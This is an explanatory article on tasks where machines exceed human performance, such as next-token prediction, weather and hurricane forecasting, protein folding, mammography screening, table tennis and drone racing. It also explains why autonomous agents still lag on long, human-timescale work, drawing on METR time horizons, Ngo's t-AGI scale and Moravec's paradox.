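# Where machines exceed human performance, and why autonomous systems acting on human timescales lag behind

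## What does it mean for a machine to exceed people, and what is a human timescale?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks people do with their minds, such as recognising a face, planning a route or writing a program. Machines overtook people at some of these tasks long ago. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, as Erdil noted in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), though software took until the 2010s to match people at outlining each cat in a photograph.

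Autonomous systems, which carry out work without a person directing each step, have a more uneven record. Some run unattended for years, but they do narrow jobs. Few can be left in charge of varied work for weeks, as a competent employee can. How surprising this is depends largely on what "better than people" and "a long time" mean, and people use both phrases loosely.

### Better than whom, and at what?

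The roboticist Hans Moravec reported in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the hundred best chess players in the world. Such a machine would have beaten almost anyone alive but would probably have lost to several dozen people, so whether it exceeded "people" depended on which people. The best computers now beat every human player. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human player, is not good at chess compared with them. They also argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others dispute. Even if they are wrong about that, calling someone good at chess compares them with other humans.

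Much current research compares machines with experts who are new to the project they are working on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software tasks, and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelance contractor, since someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. An AI system can outperform the contractor and still do worse than an engineer who has worked on the same code for years.

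Whether a machine exceeds a person can depend on the time allowed as well as on skill. In 1873 William Shanks set a record for unaided calculation by computing pi to 707 digits, which took him several years, but a slip made every digit after the 527th wrong. Moravec recounts that in 1989 a computer passed a billion digits during a few months of testing. Shanks could in principle have done every step of the computer's calculation, but the computer was faster and more accurate. In chess, by contrast, a novice who took a year over each move would probably still lose to a strong program.

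A machine that outscores people on individual tasks may still be unable to do the whole job. In a 2025 remark quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that, as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the radiology workforce was growing. He took this as a hint that even a complete list of a job's tasks may leave out part of the job. Similarly, language models, the programs behind chatbots, write plausible emails faster than any person. But Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, pointed out in 2025 that a model answering a message about a job opening lacks information about whether the recipient wants the job and what the two correspondents said when they last met.

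Tests designed for people add a further distortion. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that bar exams are designed for candidates who have not memorised large portions of the internet. A pass therefore predicts less about a language model's work as a lawyer than about a graduate's. She also complains that claims of "surpassing humans" rest on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), with little extended assessment in real settings. Her complaint applies to many headlines, but not to those about chess, where the task is simply to play the game.

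### Three clocks

Discussions of what machines can do "quickly" or "for a long time" tend to confuse three measurements. Reaction time, or latency, is the delay between an event and the system's response to it. Human-equivalent length is how long a skilled person would need for the task, regardless of how long the machine takes. Running time is how long the system operates, measured in wall-clock time.

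A system's reaction time, its running time and the time a person would need for the same work can differ widely. A racing drone's controller corrects its course within milliseconds, over a flight that lasts minutes. A coding agent may finish in an hour what would take a programmer a day. A thermostat can run for ten years, but each adjustment it makes would take a person only as long as glancing at a thermometer and turning a dial. The Stanford Cart, a camera-guided robot of the 1970s that Moravec described in *Robots That Rove* (1984), computed for about fifteen minutes before each one-metre step, so it took five hours to cross a large room, roughly a thousand times as long as a person would take to walk it.

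| System | Reaction time | Human-equivalent length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing-drone controller | milliseconds | minutes | minutes |
| Coding agent | seconds or more per step | a working day | an hour |
| Thermostat | seconds to minutes | a few seconds, over and over | years |
| Stanford Cart | about 15 minutes | well under a minute | about 5 hours |

Repeating a short task does not make it a long one, as the thermostat shows. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. A task is long in the relevant sense when its parts depend on one another, as when an engineer debugs a complex system and each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. None of the thermostat's adjustments requires that kind of memory.

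Readers can misinterpret figures about agents if they confuse how long an agent runs with how long a person would take to do the same work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human labour in the company's research organisation in mid-August. This figure sums the running time of many agents working at once, so it does not measure how many days of human work they replaced, which could be far more or far less. METR has repeatedly had to explain that its "time horizon" measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, not how long the agent can work alone.

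A human timescale is the time people ordinarily spend pursuing one purpose, such as an afternoon to fix a fault in a program, a week for an analysis, or months for a building or a clinical trial. Human-equivalent length, the time a person would need for the task, is most of what matters here, since a machine that finishes a week-long analysis in two hours has still done a week's work. But some work can't be sped up, because a trial has to wait for its patients and a builder has to wait for concrete to set. On such work, the machine must also stay on course through months of running time.

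### Rating a machine by the time its human rivals get

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a sliding scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely the ability to do whatever people can do with their minds, based on human-equivalent length. As *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines it, a system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. People in the field had long argued about when machines would reach AGI, and had mostly treated it as a line that a system either had or had not crossed.

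A one-second AGI has to beat people who are given one second to recognise objects or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. At one minute the tasks include answering questions about a short passage, and at one hour they include sitting exams, diagnosing patients and most other white-collar tasks. A one-day AGI has to outperform people at reviewing scientific papers and developing new apps, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing an operating system. A one-year AGI beats experts at basically everything. The time limits apply only to the humans. When a reader objected, Ngo replied that the whole idea was to compare what machines do in any amount of time with what people do in a limited amount.

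He expected *t* to grow gradually because long tasks are harder to learn. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people, and the further a model gets into a long task, the further it strays from the situations in its training data. Long practice runs also use more computing power and take more calendar time, so developers can collect fewer of them. Gradual growth implies that by the time a system matches experts given 100*t*, it will be far better than any human at tasks of length *t*. For example, the first machine to equal experts given a hundred minutes should far outperform any human at one-minute tasks. On this view, a machine partway up the scale would normally be superhuman over seconds and mediocre over weeks.

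The framework also implies that tasks of equal length should become feasible at around the same time. One commenter disagreed, comparing two month-long jobs, summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new type of lidar (a laser rangefinder). He thought language models could soon do the first but that the second was "forever beyond" them, because the designer spends the month building concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo granted that month-long tasks would not all become feasible at once, but maintained that they would do so closer together than one would otherwise expect. He also argued that projects longer than a year, the framework's top category, almost always split into smaller pieces, and gave the proof of Fermat's last theorem as an example. In mathematics, though, finding the right pieces is often the hard part.

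Ngo rated the systems of 2023 as one-second AGIs, close to one minute. He made what he called a "very haphazard" guess that this time would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days around 2029 or 2030. Progress on one class of task has been faster. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete METR tasks that take a person about a working week. But METR's tasks come mainly from software and neighbouring fields, and Ngo's definition asks for *most* cognitive tasks. In January, METR (2026) put the time horizon for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software, so a single *t* for a whole system hides large differences between tasks.

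### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but that giving it "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about was hard and perhaps impossible. This well-known observation conflicts with the assumption, built into any scale of human hours, that tasks that are long or laborious for people are also difficult for machines.

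One of Moravec's favourite examples was the chess computers at Carnegie Mellon, which played at grandmaster level but needed a person to type in the moves. He thought a robot built with 1991 technology to find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would be complex and unreliable. He roughly estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. The last figure relied on extrapolating from the circuitry of the retina, so it is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. He attributed the contrast to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, and people do not notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old,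 and humans are still bad at it.

Nobody has tested Moravec's paradox as a general law, and Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts that it is one. Countless tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is, and countless others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, and once they ignore both, the remaining tasks will show an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not it holds for tasks in general. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until performance improved sharply around 2012, and that machine reasoning did well in closed worlds with complete rules, like chess, but broke down in open ones.

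His selection argument seems right, and it means the paradox can't be used to forecast which abilities come next. It doesn't refute Moravec's actual comparison, or the more modest lesson that human effort is a poor guide to machine difficulty. That lesson holds even within software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the machines hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to thirty therefore adds much less difficulty than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both multiply the time by ten.

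### Five working terms

An **agent** is an AI system that works in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again.

Developers train many agents by **reinforcement learning**, a method of training by trial that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Moravec imagined a kitchen robot that could chop beef with either hand. Each option had a numerical weight. Collisions lowered the weights of recent choices and efficient work raised them, so a robot that kept hitting its elbow on a cabinet would gradually switch hands.

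**Reliability** means how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are, which its average success rate does not measure. The Stanford Cart needed about twenty accurate steps in a row to cross a room, so a vision program that was right nineteen times in twenty would have spoiled, on average, one step per crossing. A bad step would also be much worse at the top of a staircase than beside a chair.

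**Verification** is finding out whether a piece of work is correct or good enough. A chess program gets feedback at the end of every game, when it wins, loses or draws. Narayanan points out that this doesn't happen with legal arguments, because no one can give immediate and accurate feedback on millions of them.

**Delegation** is handing over a task together with the authority to make the decisions it involves. Someone with a job offer delegates the decision if they let an assistant accept or decline it, but not if they only ask the assistant to draft a reply, which they then read and change.

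### The puzzle

METR's November 2026 update extended its tests to much longer and more open-ended work, and models finished week-long tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In the same round, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). At OpenAI, agents now log more hours than the research staff, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks there in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Machines calculate, play chess and write code faster than any person, and in places better than the best people, but so far hardly anyone leaves one alone for a few months with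 the ordinary, varied work of a competent employee.

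## At what kinds of pattern inference are machines better than people?

Pattern inference means using past cases to judge a new one. A radiologist does this when noticing that a shadow resembles earlier tumours, and a reader does it when guessing how a sentence will end. Machines now do some of this better than any person, though in several of the best-known cases they were compared mainly with other software.

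### Learning from examples

Developers trained most of these systems through **supervised learning**, which uses examples that come with the right answer, such as scans labelled with whether the patient turned out to have cancer. Text needs no separate labelling, because the right answer at each point is the next word. The program turns an example into a prediction using adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. A formula called the **loss** measures how bad the prediction was, and the program uses calculus to adjust each weight in the direction that slightly reduces the loss. Training repeats this over millions of examples or more.

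Language models use a loss called cross-entropy:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of words predicted, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the word that appeared at position *i*. Suppose the text is "The cat slept on the", and the model assigns "mat" a probability of 50%, "floor" 25% and "sofa" 12.5%, with the rest spread over other words. If the next word is "floor", the loss is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. It would have been 1 bit for "mat" and 3 for "sofa". Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make "floor" more likely in such a sentence. If its probability rises to 27%, the loss falls to about 1.89 bits.

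If the model had given the word a probability of 1%, the loss would have been 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Over many sentences, a model gets the lowest loss when its probabilities match how often each word really follows. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is 2 to the power *L*. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

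### Guessing the next word

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) was the first direct comparison of people and modern language models at predicting ordinary web text. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had sixty participants work through random passages, guessing each token (a word or a piece of one) before it was revealed. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

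Some of this gap comes from the tokens, which often split words where a person wouldn't expect. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because people found the fragments confusing or because the filter also removed many rare names, which the models predict better than people do.

A second experiment tried to estimate human perplexity. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 participants saw a passage with two candidates for the next token and stated how likely each was to be correct. They did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, since it used only 120 passages and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. The method also penalises people who have a good sense of the language but are bad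 at stating probabilities.

The same people could still write more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. They also note that predicting web text well sometimes takes broader knowledge than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict the next token very well and still plan poorly. Language models have improved enormously since 2022, but that year's result is still a clear example of a machine that beat people at exactly the task its loss measured and did worse than them at a closely related one.

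### Forecasting the weather

No one forecasts next week's weather unaided, so machine-learned models are usually compared with physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a supercomputer. Machine-learned models train without using these equations, by learning to predict the next recorded state of the atmosphere from the current one, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. They forecast further ahead by feeding their own predictions back in. Several leading models trained on data from 1979 to 2017, which at four snapshots a day comes to about 57,000 states of the whole atmosphere.

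The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its machine-learned system, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures, while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. A version that produces an ensemble, or a set of possible forecasts, followed in July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors were 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement amounted to as much as an extra day's notice.

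ECMWF still runs both systems and upgraded both in 2026. AIFS has a grid spacing of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics model, so it misses finer detail. It also relies on the physics model for data. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), machine-learned models mostly train on, and start their forecasts from, reconstructions of the atmosphere that physics-based systems produce.

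Hurricane forecasting allows a more direct comparison with people. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) study many models before issuing an official forecast, and since 2025 these have included one from Google DeepMind. The centre's *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) shows that DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly more accurately than the official forecasts in 2025, from 12 to 72 hours out. In the eastern Pacific it was more accurate from 48 to 120 hours out. The forecasters did better on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day. From 2023 to 2025 they detected more of these episodes than the models available to them.

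DeepMind's lead has since grown. By early September 2026, its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted a track towards Louisiana.

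But forecasters also need to be consistent. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track was the most accurate overall, but it jumped from one run to the next while the official forecast moved steadily east. Officials deciding on an evacuation need a forecast that won't reverse six hours later, and the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to provide one.

### Can a model forecast what it has never seen?

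*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on the heat, cold and wind records set in 2018 and 2020. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, but each grid cell and time was counted separately, so one heatwave could contribute many. Overall, most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based forecast on temperature, and all of them were on wind. On the records, the physics-based forecast was more accurate at nearly every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

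Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, attribute much of the trouble to the loss function. Developers trained those models to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town has an even chance of reaching 34°C or 42°C tomorrow, and its record is 40°C. Even a model that has the odds exactly right would minimise its expected squared error by forecasting 38°C, which is below the record. A single run of a physics model simulates one of the two outcomes, so it forecasts a new record about half the time.

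A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which can show both possibilities. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The AI ensembles outperformed it at every lead time examined, including on record temperatures. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than every member of the physics ensemble predicted, so a forecaster relying on it would have had no sign of them. The figure for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's rate to a similar level, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

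Wessel and colleagues show that learning from past weather doesn't in itself stop a model from forecasting a record. But they looked at one year and only at heat, and the models in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues did underpredict records, whatever the reason.

### Working out the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Every two years, an experiment called CASP tests how well software can predict this shape from the amino acid sequence. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not yet made public, and research groups submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the programs by how closely their predictions match the laboratory structures.

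In 2020 AlphaFold2, a DeepMind program, largely solved the problem for single proteins. By the 2024 round, which drew 110 research groups, accuracy had almost stopped rising. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to experimental error, because predictions for most proteins already agree with experiment about as closely as that error allows. For three targets, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structures.

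For much of CASP's history, entries with human input did better than fully automatic servers, but in 2024 an automatic server had the best overall score on single proteins. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* describes a group that submitted AlphaFold3's output both unchanged and with manual adjustments to large targets. The adjustments made no significant difference.

Machines predict molecular structures less well when they have fewer clues to work from. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related ones from many species, because positions that change together over evolution often touch in the folded shape. An antibody and the molecule it binds don't share that evolutionary history. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the multi-part targets, especially antibody pairings, as very hard, and each group got only about a quarter of these targets right. For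 RNA, a molecule related to DNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did very poorly unless a similar known structure could serve as a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

### Reading mammograms

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared AI-supported breast screening with radiologists working unaided. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual Swedish practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas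 for them.

In a mammography trial, AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of breast cancers, against 73.8% for standard double reading. Both approaches cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of the trial, which found that radiologists had 44% less screen-reading work with AI support.

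The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference of about one woman in 5,000. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did.

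The trial compared one or two radiologists using software with two working without it. It is strong evidence that the combination is better at finding cancers, but it didn't test the software alone.

### Where the advantage comes from, and how it fails

Machines learn from far more examples than people do. No forecaster could study 57,000 maps of the global atmosphere, and a person can read only a small fraction of the text in a language model's training data. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that the AI models find relationships in past records too subtle for a person to extract.

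Many of those relationships are weak, and a program can combine clues that a person would ignore. Suppose a faint feature of a scan multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.3. A radiologist could reasonably disregard it, but ten such features, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 1.3 to the tenth power, or nearly 14, which turns a risk of 1 in 200 into about 1 in 15.

Software doesn't tire either. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, read 150 to 200 imaging studies per night shift for a decade (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). A program applies the same weights to the last scan of the night as to the first. It is hard to say how much this matters compared with the number of examples, because the results above don't separate the two.

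A program that relies on examples can also learn the wrong thing, since it will use any cue that lowers its loss. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine, a program could learn to recognise the machine's images and score well without learning much about disease. It would then misjudge patients at a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone.

Errors in the training examples can also persist in a model's predictions. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2, under its research name FGN, located tropical cyclones more accurately than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the 2025 cyclones scored, but underestimated their peak winds. ERA5, the historical dataset that supplied most of its training data, also understates cyclone winds. Although the developers had trained the model further on more realistic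 data, its wind strengths remained close to ERA5's.

### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10% over the decade, that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and that 7,469 radiology jobs were open in May 2026. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

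Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures such as guiding a catheter through a blood vessel. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies physician labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others. In the announcement of the MASAI trial's results, quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers suggested that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times.

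However, the radiology workforce could grow even if software reads scans very well, so the employment figures are weaker evidence than they look. An ageing population needs more scans, and AI tools have made imaging faster and cheaper, so there are more scans to read. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Payment rules also matter, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.

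Software can also add to the work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check which findings are real. In MASAI, the workload fell because the risk score could remove the second reading. With a tool that only flags possible problems, the radiologist still has to read the whole scan and must also check the flags. Andrew Moriarity, a practising radiologist, said in Issue Number One (2026) that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as an ordinary car, and that he thought healthcare AI was still much nearer to that stage.

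Some software now reads medical images alone. US regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, and Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that a few medical-imaging products may operate without a physician seeing the image. One is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software that reports on breast screens with no direct review by a radiologist (Blake 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). The certificate is valid in 32 countries but covers only normal exams. Vara's software can process thousands of mammograms on its own, but it makes the same short decision each time, and a radiologist still has to read any suspicious scan.

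## How do machines beat people at fast physical control?

In the past few years, machines have beaten champion drone pilots and professional table tennis players. They react five to ten times faster than people, and they practise in simulators, where crashes do no damage. A table tennis robot still always acts on slightly outdated measurements, because the ball keeps moving while the robot computes its response. Vara's software can take longer over a mammogram because the image doesn't change.

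### The control loop

A fast controller repeatedly measures its surroundings, estimates their current state, chooses an action and sends commands to its motors. Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, is a useful example because *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes each of these steps in detail.

Nine cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second, and a computer combines their images to locate it to within about 3 millimetres. The robot also needs to know the ball's spin, which is harder to measure, because spin curves the ball's path through the air and changes the direction of its bounce. To measure spin, three more devices follow the ball with moving mirrors and a telephoto lens and record the logo printed on it as it turns. They use event cameras, which register only changes in brightness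 at each pixel, so the logo hardly blurs.

The controller combines these measurements into a **state estimate**, which contains all the information it needs to act. Ace's state estimate consists of the last 15 readings of the ball's position and spin, and the position and motion of the robot's joints.

The **policy** is the rule that turns a state into an action. Ace's policy is a neural network, a program whose weights come from training. Every 32 milliseconds, it picks a target position and speed for each of the robot's eight joints. Other software works out a smooth movement towards those targets and checks that the arm could make it and then stop without hitting the table or itself. If not, the arm follows the last stopping movement that passed the check. The software sends commands to the motors a thousand times a second. The loop then repeats with newer measurements, so the robot can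 correct a poor estimate while it is still swinging.

### What a delay costs

The *Supplementary Information* to the paper breaks down Ace's latency and compares it with a published figure for elite players.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Photograph and locate the ball | 10.2 ms |
| Choose a movement and check it | about 5 ms |
| Pass it to the motors and get a response | about 5 ms |
| **Ace, total** | **20.2 ms** |
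| **Elite player, total** | **232 ms** |

A ball travelling at 20 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in 20 milliseconds and, ignoring air resistance, 4 metres in 200. Air resistance would reduce the second distance to about 3.1 metres, but the ball would still travel more than the 2.74-metre length of a table-tennis table before a player who waited to see it could respond. People return such shots by reading the opponent's swing and moving early. This works less well when the ball does something they couldn't predict from the swing. In one rally the ball clipped the net, and Ace's arm began to change course 49 milliseconds later. That is longer than the total latency in the table, probably because the policy chooses a new action only every 32 milliseconds and couldn't respond to the ball's new path until its next choice.

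Speed helps more at some steps than at others. Sony's researchers replayed recorded shots to versions of the policy and simulated the robot's response. The slower the sensors, the smaller the share of balls the robot returned. But a policy that chose actions twice as often also did worse, probably because it had to learn a longer chain of decisions for each shot.

A delay also does less harm if the controller has been trained with it. Policies trained with two or four times the true sensor delay returned fewer balls on average. A University of Illinois team had a related problem when it moved its software onto a real racing drone, where the sensor delays varied too much. "Robotics breaks when physics changes," team member Mitra said in the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*.

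### Practising in a simulator

Engineers train these policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator, a program that calculates how the drone or ball would move. They use a simulator because a policy behaves almost at random early in training and would soon wreck a real drone.

Ace practised single shots, not whole matches. The simulator sent a ball towards the robot, and the attempt ended when the robot hit it, missed it or was about to collide with something. The reward depended on whether the robot missed, touched the ball without returning it, or returned it, with extra terms for qualities such as speed, spin or aim. Dürr and colleagues couldn't simply reward winning, because they had no adequate model of how a human opponent would move and reply. About 60% of the simulated balls came from statistical models of shots by real players, from beginners to elite, and the rest were synthetic.

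A second network, the critic, estimated how well each attempt was likely to turn out. The critic received the ball's exact simulated position, while the policy received only delayed, noisy readings like those from real cameras. This gave the policy accurate feedback without letting it depend on information it would lack in a match.

The main difficulty is that a simulator is never quite right. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the **reality gap**. Its effects are easy to see in Ace's model of air resistance, which slows the ball by

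*a* = *c* ρ π *r*² *v*² / (2*m*)

where *c* is the drag coefficient (0.55), ρ the density of air (1.204 kg/m³), *r* the ball's radius (2 cm), *m* its mass (2.7 g) and *v* its speed. At 20 metres per second the deceleration is about 62 metres per second squared, six times the acceleration of gravity. If the true drag were 10% higher than the simulated drag, the ball would be about 6 centimetres short of its predicted position after a fifth of a second, which is most of the distance from the centre of a racket to its edge.

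Robin Ferede, who helped build a racing drone at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that his group first trained neural networks to copy mathematically optimal flights. The networks flew perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones, and improving the model never removed the gap between simulated and real flight.

One remedy is **domain randomisation**, which varies the simulated drone slightly between training flights, for example by weakening the motors or increasing the drag. If the simulated motors always had the same strength, a network could learn to pass within a few centimetres of a gate's edge, and a real drone with slightly weaker motors would hit the gate. A network trained with motors of varying strength learns to leave more room.

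*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) varied most properties of the simulated Delft drone by 40 to 50% in either direction for all but the fastest of its networks. On the drone's fastest real lap, the measured forces differed substantially from the basic model and at times went beyond a 30% margin, but the drone still finished. Real lap times were close to simulated ones, but simulated crash rates were a poorer guide because the simulator left out the drone's errors in judging its position from camera images.

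Randomisation limits performance, since a policy that must cope with weak motors can't fully exploit strong ones. The Delft team found a clear trade-off between speed and reliability. Its most reliable network completed 88% of 43 real flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds. The fastest network took under 17 seconds. It had trained with some properties varied by as little as 15%, but it also had a different reward, so randomisation isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

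Engineers can also correct the simulator with measurements from the real machine. The University of Zurich group that built Swift, an earlier racing drone, flew it around the track while a motion-capture system recorded its precise position. They used the recordings to model how its sensing and flight differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further. The resulting drone was very fast, but the corrections applied only to that drone on that track.

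### Racing drones against champions

In drone racing, pilots wearing video goggles steer small quadcopters through a series of gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reported that Swift, an autonomous drone, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. Its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. Swift's latency was about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it left the start on average 120 milliseconds before them.

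It also took tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift planned further ahead than the pilots, who plan only about one gate into the future. Swift's motion sensors also measured the drone's acceleration, which a pilot standing on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Only two of Swift's ten losses came from being slower, and in the other eight it hit a gate or its opponent.

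The Zurich researchers had set up their race themselves. At the April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, the organisers supplied the drones, designed the track, and banned motion capture and other outside aids. Each autonomous drone had a single forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. The race was two laps of an indoor course with 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide.

TU Delft's drone won both the time trial for autonomous drones and a knockout tournament against human pilots, in which it beat three former world champions. It reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 km/h. Its control network has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, small enough to run on the drone's flight controller, and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Earlier systems usually output a thrust and a rate of turn, which conventional software converted into motor commands. Removing that step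 cut the delay and let the network use the motors' full range.

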